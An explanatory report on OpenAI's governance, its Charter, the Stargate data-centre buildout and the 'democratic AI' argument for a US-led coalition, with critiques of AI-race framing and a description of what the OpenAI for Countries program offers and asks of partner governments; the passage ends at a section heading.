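# OpenAI's democratic AI strategy and the OpenAI for Countries program

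## OpenAI, its Charter and the tools of the strategy

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company based in California, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Since July 2024 it has argued that the United States and its allies must lead in AI so that a "democratic" form of the technology prevails over an authoritarian one. In May 2025 it began offering agreements to foreign governments through a program called OpenAI for Countries. It also works for US defence and security agencies. All of this work falls under the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018 in which the company committed itself to benefiting all humanity.

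### A company under a nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to expand its research and products. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC in a reorganisation in October 2025. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company with ordinary shareholders whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose.

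The Foundation controls the company through special voting rights. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can replace them at any time. When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation held only 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was then worth about $130 billion, which implies $500 billion for the whole company. A year later, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a funding round at more than double that value, $1.25 trillion, and a plan to list the shares in 2027. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 it held $140.2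 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares.

OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed course after the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, intervened. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state then set conditions for not objecting to the new plan. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security issues. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model.

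The Foundation has less control over the company outside safety and security. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group that had campaigned against the original plan, calls the result a substantial improvement on that plan but points to several gaps. All but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and a second was due to leave the company's board within a year, so the people who oversee the company are largely the people who run it. Other shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The rule that puts the mission before profit on safety and security issues does not explicitly cover other decisions where the two might conflict, such as lobbying. The same seems true of contracts with foreign governments, unless they raise a safety or security issue.

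### The mission and the Charter

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". Its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice notes. OpenAI does not have to build AGI itself to succeed, since it will also "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome".

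OpenAI's mission statement used to be longer. In filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reprinted, OpenAI said its goal was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that it wanted to help the world build safe AI. The current statement omits both points. Safety is, however, one of the four principles in the Charter.

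Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It adds, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee, looks after another's affairs and must put that person's interests first. OpenAI expects to need substantial resources, and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

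The Charter's "Long-term safety" section first commits OpenAI to doing the research that safe AGI requires and getting other developers to adopt it. OpenAI then worries that the last stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI therefore promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or name anyone to judge whether a rival qualifies. It also does not limit the promise by country, so on a plain reading the "project" could be a company or a government laboratory anywhere in the world.

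In the Charter's "Technical leadership" section, OpenAI explains why it competes. It holds that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The passage is about OpenAI's own leadership, and the Charter doesn't mention leadership by any nation or group of nations.

Under "Cooperative orientation", OpenAI says it will cooperate with other research and policy institutions and seeks "a global community working together to address AGI's global challenges". It also commits to providing public goods, which in 2018 included publishing most of its research. It expected security and safety concerns to reduce this publishing over time and to make sharing work on safety, policy and standards more important.

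The Charter has since gained some official standing. As a condition of the 2025 reorganisation, Delaware required the company to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. In a signed memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) required the company to publish the text as the principles it will use. The Charter is still not part of the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that the promise to stop and assist would be legally binding only if it were included there.

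In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer list that names democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He writes that OpenAI will resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". He also expects periods when the company must work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. The list does not include a promise to stop competing, and Altman does not mention the Charter or say whether his principles replace it.

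### Compute, electric power and export controls

Training and running AI models both require large numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres. The industry calls this capacity "compute".

In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a model, and the chips adjust the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its output improves. Training a leading model occupies a great many chips for weeks or months. Because the chips must constantly exchange data, developers tend to concentrate them in one site or a few. The finished weights are a set of files. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, but a customer who only has access to the service depends on the owner to keep it available.

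The other purpose is inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. A single answer takes little computing, but the total grows with the number of users and tasks. A company can spread this work over many sites, so a country can host inference for its citizens even if it can't train its own model and never holds the weights.

Governments care about compute partly because its location affects which laws apply to it. A country's own courts and regulators can reach a data centre at home, while one abroad is also subject to another state's laws. Governments also worry that if hospitals, tax offices and armed forces come to rely on AI, a foreign supplier or government that can cut off the service will have leverage over them. The best chips are also scarce, since only a few firms can design or manufacture them. Many governments now say they want "sovereign AI", meaning capacity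 that they can govern under their own law, though they disagree about how much control this requires.

Companies usually measure a data centre by the electric power it can draw. A megawatt is a million watts and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, or the average demand of roughly 800,000 American homes. Power is a convenient measure because a site's grid connection and cooling last for decades, while its owner may replace the chips every few years.

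Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, however. The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centres using satellite images and company filings. Its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects that a site under construction in Texas will have 857 megawatts for its computers, at a capital cost of $32.5 billion, and will match the output of about 2.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. That is about 340 watts for each H100's worth of computing, roughly half of what an H100 draws at full load. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, so a gigawatt supports more computing over time. Announced power figures are also not always comparable. Some cover only the power that reaches the computers, while others cover the whole site or the power plants that will feed it, and most give the capacity expected at completion.

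Export controls give the US government a say in where such sites can be built. Companies need official permission, usually a licence, to send certain goods and technology, including advanced AI chips, to certain countries. American firms design most of these chips, and the rules can also cover chips made in Taiwan with American technology. Officials can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it, such as limits on who may use the chips. A government that wants a large data centre full of Nvidia hardware may therefore need US approval as well as funding.

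### Stargate

OpenAI's main vehicle for obtaining compute is Stargate, which it presented at the White House with President Trump in January 2025. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in data centres for OpenAI in the United States, with $100 billion of it to be deployed immediately. The first shareholders were to be OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the American cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. The technology partners were Arm, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI. The founders justified the project on security as well as economic grounds, saying it would provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America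 and its allies".

By September 2025, the name Stargate had a wider meaning. SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* (2025) calls it OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform". The partners described a commitment of $500 billion and 10 gigawatts, and announced five more American sites, which brought the planned total to nearly 7 gigawatts. Most of that growth depended on a separate agreement between OpenAI and Oracle for up to 4.5 gigawatts, worth more than $300 billion over five years. The first campus, in Abilene, Texas, was already running some training and inference.

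Other firms own much of this hardware. The chips at the Milam site belong to SoftBank, and those at another site belong to Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. OpenAI uses the chips at both sites. Construction is well short of the headline figures. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found work under way at all seven US locations, with 0.6 gigawatts in operation, all of it at Abilene, and more than 9 gigawatts projected by 2029. Plans also change. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* covers a cancelled expansion at Abilene. OpenAI said it had chosen to put the extra capacity elsewhere.

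OpenAI took on a further obligation in August 2026, when it signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio that a SoftBank subsidiary will own, with at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure to support it. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reports that the first 0.8 gigawatts should start up in 2028 and that Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. Press reports that Deutscher collected put OpenAI's total commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion in July 2026, against annualised revenue of about $50 billion that autumn. Altman concedes that it may "look weird" to buy so much compute on relatively small revenue and to push for data centres "all around the world", but he argues that universal prosperity needs cheap and plentiful AI. With commitments this large, OpenAI also has a plain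 commercial interest in governments that will host, finance or buy its services.

### The three parts of the strategy

OpenAI's strategy combines an argument for a US-led coalition on AI, agreements with foreign governments and work for the US government. Altman made the argument in a newspaper op-ed in July 2024, saying the coalition should keep authoritarian governments from setting the terms on which the world uses AI. The agreements come mainly from OpenAI for Countries, which the company launched on 7 May 2025. They vary by government, and some include data centres under the Stargate name.

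At home, OpenAI supplies its technology to American defence and security agencies. It also asks the US government for policies that would help it build and export, including easier permission to send chips to partner countries. It supports these requests with the op-ed's claim that American leadership will keep AI democratic.

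## The argument for a US-led coalition

The reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy comes from an op-ed that the Washington Post published on 25 July 2024. Altman, in *Who will control the future of AI?*, described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies develop "a global AI that spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it". In the other, states or movements that "don't share our values" use AI to strengthen and extend their power. Written out in steps, his argument runs as follows:

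1. The United States leads in AI, but its lead is not secure.
2. If authoritarian states took the lead, they would use AI to entrench their own power and threaten other countries.
3. If the United States and its allies keep the lead, they will spread AI's benefits widely.
4. The world will get one of these outcomes, because "there is no third option".
5. A US-led coalition of like-minded countries must therefore act now to stay ahead.

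Altman argues that the US lead in AI is insecure because authoritarian governments will spend enormous sums to catch up. He quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world" and cites China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. He predicts that such governments would keep the scientific, medical and educational gains for themselves, force American and other companies to share user data, spy on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons.

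He offers much less support for the claim that an American lead would spread the benefits. He credits the US political system with letting companies, entrepreneurs and academics innovate. This may explain why the country is ahead, but not why it would share the benefits. His conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the coalition can keep its lead without sacrificing too much safety.

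### The four policies

Altman first asks American companies to improve their security, with the government's help, so that hackers can't steal model weights or training data. He then turns to infrastructure, which he calls "destiny". He argues that early broadband networks kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution, and that data centres and power plants could keep it at the centre of AI. He wants the government and companies to build many more of them together, and to train more researchers and engineers.

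His third policy is "commercial diplomacy". He says Washington should clarify how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules as other countries build data centres, and decide which chips, training data and code those data centres may hold, since some code may be too sensitive to leave the United States. Altman expects the American lead to attract new members to the coalition while other countries compete for access. He also wants developers in those countries to have open-source models, and says the contest is partly about "exporting the values that the technology upholds".

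The fourth policy is to find new ways of setting international norms, especially on safety. Altman suggests three models:

- an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites
- a network of national AI safety institutes, combined with an investment fund
- a body like ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, which the US government set up and later made independent

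The investment fund looks like an early version of OpenAI for Countries. Countries "committed to abiding by democratic AI protocols" could draw on it to expand their own computing capacity. Altman wants the global south and other countries "historically left behind" to have a role in setting norms, though he doesn't propose giving them any say over American exports. He also says that setting norms will require the United States to "engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". China would thus join safety talks while the coalition worked to stay ahead of it.

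In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, published the same day as the op-ed, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group for mandatory AI safety rules, agreed with Altman on cybersecurity and clear export controls but called these measures insufficient. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, says Altman wants to "position the AI sector as a national champion", as other emerging industries have done to win subsidies. OpenAI stands to gain from much of the plan, since public help with data centres would lower its costs and clear export rules would open markets. That is a reason to check the plan's premises carefully, but it doesn't show that they are false.

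### Altman's earlier remarks on China

In June 2023, thirteen months before the op-ed, Altman had instead called for cooperation with China on AI safety. He spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research body supported by the Chinese science ministry and the city government. According to Zheng, in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, he said the stakes for global cooperation "have never been higher". He praised China's AI talent and said that alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, "requires the best minds from around the world". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that he also cited the IAEA as a precedent.

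The two positions are compatible in principle. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while competing to build them, and Altman kept the IAEA comparison in the op-ed. But his emphasis changed. In Beijing he presented Chinese researchers as necessary to making AI safe, while a year later he presented their government mainly as a danger and put dialogue with it last on his list.

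The talk of rivalry predated 2024. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 history of the idea, cites a New Yorker report on Altman's 2017 meetings with US intelligence officials. Altman told them that China was running an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official came to see the claim as merely "a sales pitch".

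OpenAI has since returned to favouring cooperation. In May 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane also compared the body to the IAEA and suggested building it from the US government's AI testing centre and similar institutes abroad. White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI. Capelouto's *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China* (2026) reports that in September an OpenAI executive called communication between the two countries a "starting place".

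### Amodei's "entente"

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar coalition in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente" and credited the idea to a draft from the research organisation RAND. As Transformer summarises the plan, allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting rivals' access to key chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI.

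Altman and Amodei both want democracies to stay ahead and to use access to AI as an inducement. Amodei is more open about coercion. In the op-ed, Altman asks only for clarity on export controls, and he doesn't say what would happen to a country that stayed outside the coalition.

The two companies have since moved further apart on chips. *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Altman's framing with Amodei's demand for tighter export controls. OpenAI has largely stopped lobbying for strict limits on chip sales to China. Altman questioned such limits in an interview with Politico that autumn, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) condenses and translates. He argued that governments are treating chips like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, even though a developer can train a model in one country and send the weights to another over a network. This is true of finished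 models, but the recipient still needs chips to run them, so export controls can still limit how widely a country uses AI.

Critics have raised objections to the entente that are also relevant to Altman's version. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. A critic in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and argues that Amodei is handing a dangerous technology to an aggressive American military. A US-led coalition depends heavily on how the US government behaves, and Altman does not say in his op-ed what the other members should do if Washington misuses its lead.

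### What OpenAI means by "democratic AI"

Altman never defined "democratic AI" in the op-ed. He used the phrase for AI from democratic countries, and wrote that such AI was ahead because democracy had empowered American companies and researchers. In March 2025, OpenAI tied the phrase more closely to the United States. Its submission to the White House on AI policy, which Transformer quotes, called for "American-led AI built on democratic principles" to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. The submission mentions China more than 30 times.

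A definition came two months later, when OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries. Democratic AI, it announced, means developing, using and deploying AI in a way that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". OpenAI gave three examples:

- people's freedom to decide how they use and steer AI
- limits that stop governments from using AI "to amass control"
- a free market that ensures free competition

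OpenAI's examples of its principles do not include elected government, independent courts, a free press or a legal opposition. The examples are not a complete list, and OpenAI says in the same announcement that respect for "democratic processes and human rights" is critical to AI safety. But it does not make elections a condition of partnership or name anyone to judge whether a partner qualifies.

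The new definition therefore describes how people and governments use AI, whereas the op-ed had divided the world by type of government. There is a case for this change, since an elected government can use AI for mass surveillance and people under an unelected one may still benefit from a private, uncensored tool. But it also lets an autocracy join the coalition against authoritarian AI by promising to follow the principles, a possibility that OpenAI's agreement in the United Arab Emirates soon tested. Altman had warned in the op-ed that authoritarian states use whatever technology they have to entrench themselves. If that is right, such promises deserve little trust, but if some of these states can be trusted, the choice between the two sides is less stark than he made it.

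### How secure the American lead is

Events since 2024 support Altman's claim that the lead is insecure. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked similarly. Altman told CNBC in February 2026 that Chinese companies were "near the frontier" in some areas, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026).

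By then the Chinese companies were strongest in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run. By July 2026 the world's most capable open models all came from China, according to *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026). A security firm had just claimed that one of them, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, equalled Anthropic's Mythos. Kahn doubts this because Mythos was unusual for its ability to combine software flaws into a working attack, which is harder than finding them. Later that month Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

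The gap may be larger among unreleased models. Altman said in the autumn interview that OpenAI's best internal model was far stronger than any Chinese company's, though he would not put the difference in months. He presumably had to estimate how strong the unreleased Chinese models were.

The United States and China are also competing in more than one area of AI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) puts the United States ahead in large models that can act on a user's behalf and in commercial software, and China ahead in "physical AI", such as robots. In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Sam Altman worried about China's AI progress*, Altman similarly doubts that the question will be as simple as which country is ahead, and says China can probably build inference capacity faster.

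A shrinking lead makes Altman's call to act more urgent, but it also raises doubts about what acting would achieve. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that knowledge about AI leaks so quickly that a leader's progress helps its rivals. Their main example is OpenAI's o1. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked and so where to put their effort. Rivals can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to distillation campaigns by DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies.

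Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that companies and governments have held some technological leads for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the finest chips. They attribute these leads to huge investment and unwritten factory know-how, whereas AI methods spread through papers, public services and staff who change jobs. But AI also depends on advanced chips, and a large supply of them takes years to build, while an algorithm can leak in months. The United States can therefore probably defend a lead in computing capacity for longer than a lead in ideas.

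A short lead could also matter a great deal if AI systems began to improve themselves, because each improvement would speed up the next. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would make a lead permanent. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, and rivals to catch up once their own systems start improving themselves too. Whether such a lead would last is unsettled, and the value of staying a few months ahead depends heavily on it.

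### What China wants and what it shares

Many American arguments for developing AI quickly assume that China is racing towards AGI. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, calls this a powerful but misleading narrative. He says Chinese strategy prioritizes long-term development, while Silicon Valley companies pursue superintelligence.

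Transformer gives the evidence in more detail, drawing on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. China's most comprehensive national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't moved to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state AGI project would probably need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but Chinese developers spend far less than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

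This is good evidence against a state-led sprint to AGI, although published plans can't rule out secret work and priorities can change. It is weaker evidence against the op-ed, in which Altman wrote that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, its declared goal since 2017. His warning about surveillance and cyberweapons also doesn't depend on China seeking AGI, because a government can do a great deal of censorship and monitoring with ordinary AI.

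Altman's prediction that authoritarian states would "keep a close hold" on the benefits has fared worse. Chinese companies have released some of their best models for anyone to use, while OpenAI sells access to closed ones. A foreign business can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, which, as Kahn notes, removes the risk that data leaks back to China. Kahn also notes a serious drawback, which is that users can strip the safeguards out of any open model, making it more useful to criminals.

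In June 2025 OpenAI warned that the Chinese startup Zhipu was winning contracts with governments and state-owned firms in Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Quartz's *OpenAI says a Chinese startup is gaining ground* quotes OpenAI as saying that Zhipu aims to "lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before American or European rivals can. Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* (2025) describes Zhipu's offer as an alternative to OpenAI for Countries. A year later an OpenAI executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. In Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive answers that American companies should not be afraid to use "excellent" Chinese models.

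The concern about dependence is reasonable, since a government that builds its services around one supplier will find it hard to switch. But Altman proposed much the same approach for the United States when he called for open models to strengthen the coalition and for exports that carry American values. Zhipu also competes directly with OpenAI for government customers, so OpenAI has a commercial interest in how Zhipu is seen.

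### Whether there are only two options

The op-ed's claim that there is no third option is its weakest step. A third possibility is that nobody keeps a lasting lead and countries use a mix of American and Chinese systems. The spread of open models has already moved the world in this direction.

Another is an agreement that includes China. Altman himself calls for dialogue with China and a possible IAEA for AI, and Lehane's proposal would make China a member of the governing body. In October 2026 Altman described to OpenAI's staff three ways of developing AI safely, none of which is simply a victory of democracies over autocracies. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported his remarks. A Chinese account of that report, Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), lists the three as international regulation on the IAEA model, a merger of the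 leading laboratories, and one company pulling far enough ahead to stop everyone else. Altman preferred international regulation and rejected the dominance of one company.

The op-ed also leaves out outcomes in which both sides lose. In his Politico interview, Altman said AI could go badly if people lost control of it, or if safety rules concentrated power in a few companies or a single superpower. Either could happen even if the United States led in AI.

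Altman's claim is easier to defend if it is only about who trains the most capable models. So far American and Chinese companies have dominated that work, and a country without a leading developer may have to choose which of them to rely on. But this narrower claim is about suppliers in the next few years, and it would not show that everyone's political future depends on one coalition winning.

### Whether an American lead spreads the benefits

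American companies have made AI widely available. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, many of them outside the United States, and a large share use it for free. These companies have a commercial reason to keep adding users, which supports Altman's view that more computing power for US firms means more access for everyone else.

Foreign users have less security than these numbers suggest. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, any foreign national needed a licence to use them, even inside the United States and even if employed by Anthropic, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 worldwide. The government lifted the restrictions about two weeks later. Kahn argues that by then potential customers had learned that relying on American models for anything essential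 could be unwise, a view he found especially common in Europe. Also in June, OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Kahn (2026) reports in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*.

The government may have had sound security reasons in both cases, but the episode with Anthropic's models showed that American leadership lets Washington withdraw a technology from its allies at short notice. Wide access under a US lead therefore depends on companies and officials continuing to choose it. Altman seems to recognise the problem, since he told Politico that he wants the United States to have the strongest models and the most computing power but not to be the only country that gains. In his op-ed, he proposes no mechanism to bind Washington to this aim.

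### Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

Some critics argue that the op-ed's language is dangerous. Transformer quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Such an advantage would be a lead so great that rivals could no longer resist. According to the article, the story distorts reality and could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

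Arbel and Tokson explain how this could happen through what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. One government invests in AI because it fears falling behind. Its rival can't be sure that this is defensive, so it invests more as well. The first government then takes the response as proof that the race is real. Both end up less secure, and developers on both sides have less time for testing and a ready excuse for skipping it. OpenAI expresses a similar worry in its Charter about a race that leaves no time for safety precautions.

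Some evidence supports parts of this account. Brookings notes that American restrictions have given Chinese policymakers reason to build a self-reliant chip industry. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". An American researcher told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Within the United States, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the literature and found that the cold war framing owes much to officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security.

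But rhetoric can't be the whole cause. China announced its goal of AI leadership in 2017, and American fears of losing a race date from then. Economic and military rivalry would have pushed both countries to invest in AI even if Altman had never written about it. The evidence fits the more modest claim that race talk has made an existing competition harder to restrain.

The best reply to the critics is that a country can't end a race by dropping out. If only American laboratories slowed down, Chinese developers a few months behind could soon overtake them and supply the models that everyone else uses. The United States would also lose much of its bargaining power in any negotiation over limits. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Altman made a similar argument to his staff, saying that OpenAI could not risk giving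 up its competitive position while it waited for others to coordinate.

This is a strong argument against a long unilateral pause, but a weaker one against what many critics propose. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, and ask only that the government weigh AI's risks against its benefits as it does for medicines or power plants. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask Washington to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. If knowledge leaks as fast as Arbel and Tokson believe, a slower leader would also slow the rivals who copy it, though by less as Chinese laboratories make more discoveries of their own.

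The remaining disagreement is over whether a US lead would make a deal with China more likely. Lehane believes the United States can use its advantage to build a global system that includes China. The theory of the security dilemma suggests that trying to stay ahead could instead make Beijing more suspicious and less willing to accept limits. The two governments have begun to discuss AI, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the presidents' summit in May with making the approach to it more pragmatic. It is too early for the talks to show which view is right.

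## What OpenAI for Countries offers and asks in return

Altman's op-ed proposed a fund that partner countries could draw on, and OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, also asks them to put money in. Lehane traced the program to the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, where several governments had shown interest in having their own Stargate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*. OpenAI offered them "formalized infrastructure collaborations" in coordination with the US government. It aimed for ten projects with individual countries or regions in the first phase.

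The offer has five parts: data centres in the partner country, a customised ChatGPT for its citizens, security and safety controls, a national start-up fund, and investment by the partner in the wider Stargate project. OpenAI published no prices or ownership terms for any of them. Lehane said there would be no one-size-fits-all deal, so the terms appear only in individual agreements, some of which don't disclose them.

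### Who pays and who owns

Data centres were the core of the original offer. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* reports that participating countries would help fund them, and The Decoder says OpenAI would contribute too. OpenAI promised to "help build" the capacity but did not say who would own or operate it. In Norway and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), it works with other companies to build the sites and becomes the sites' first customer, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. In Australia, the local company NEXTDC is to develop an A$7 billion campus. OpenAI is closer to a tenant than an owner in these countries, as it is at the American sites where SoftBank or Oracle owns the chips.

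This arrangement gives OpenAI computing capacity near its foreign users while others pay much of the construction cost. OpenAI probably takes on some risk, because developers usually want a large customer to commit before they build. The partner country gets local industry and a place to keep sensitive data under its own law. OpenAI promises to support "the sovereignty of a country's data", which is a narrower commitment than giving the country control over the AI that processes the data.

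OpenAI owns the models behind the customised ChatGPT and runs the service. It promised to adapt the product to each country's language and culture, and to use it to improve healthcare, education and public services. It did not say whether governments would pay for their citizens' access. A year later, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Malta that offers citizens a free year of ChatGPT Plus, the standard paid plan, if they complete a course on AI. The announcement does not say how much the Maltese government pays, if anything. OpenAI gains users who may subscribe when the free year ends, and public services that adopt the product become customers that would find it hard to leave. OpenAI also limits the customisation. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows a local version to change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance of the facts.

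OpenAI is responsible for the security and safety controls, which include physical protection for the data centres, and says it will keep investing in them. It lists these controls among the things it will do for partners, but they mainly protect its models, and for partners many of them are in effect conditions of access. Under the same heading, OpenAI said it was keen to work on "global democratic input to shape AI", but it did not propose a way for partner countries to provide that input.

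The start-up fund was to combine local capital with OpenAI's. OpenAI named no amount and did not say who would choose the companies or own the shares. It would benefit whatever the terms, because start-ups that build on its models become its customers. By January 2026 it was promoting start-up accelerators, which are short support programs for young companies, and its list of new offerings did not include a joint fund. The Greek accelerator accepted 21 of 240 applicants and provides OpenAI's technology, credits for using it, and mentoring. Credits and advice cost OpenAI less than cash, but they are also worth less to a country that hoped for a share in the companies' growth.

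In return, partner countries "would invest in expanding the global Stargate Project", and therefore in what OpenAI calls "continued US-led AI leadership". Ten days later OpenAI specified that this meant Stargate "here in the U.S." The clearest example is the program's first agreement, which OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes as "dual investments": a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi and Emirati money for Stargate sites in America. Partners may earn a return on such investments, but OpenAI did not say at launch what stake or return they would get. For OpenAI, the money is another source of capital for a very expensive construction program.

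OpenAI does not seem to ask this of every country. The Maltese announcement mentions no such investment. In Singapore, OpenAI (2026) said it would itself commit more than S$300 million, along with its first applied AI laboratory outside the United States and more than 200 technical jobs. The request makes most sense for a state with a large investment fund, and few of OpenAI's partners have one as large as the UAE's.

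### How OpenAI's executives explained the program

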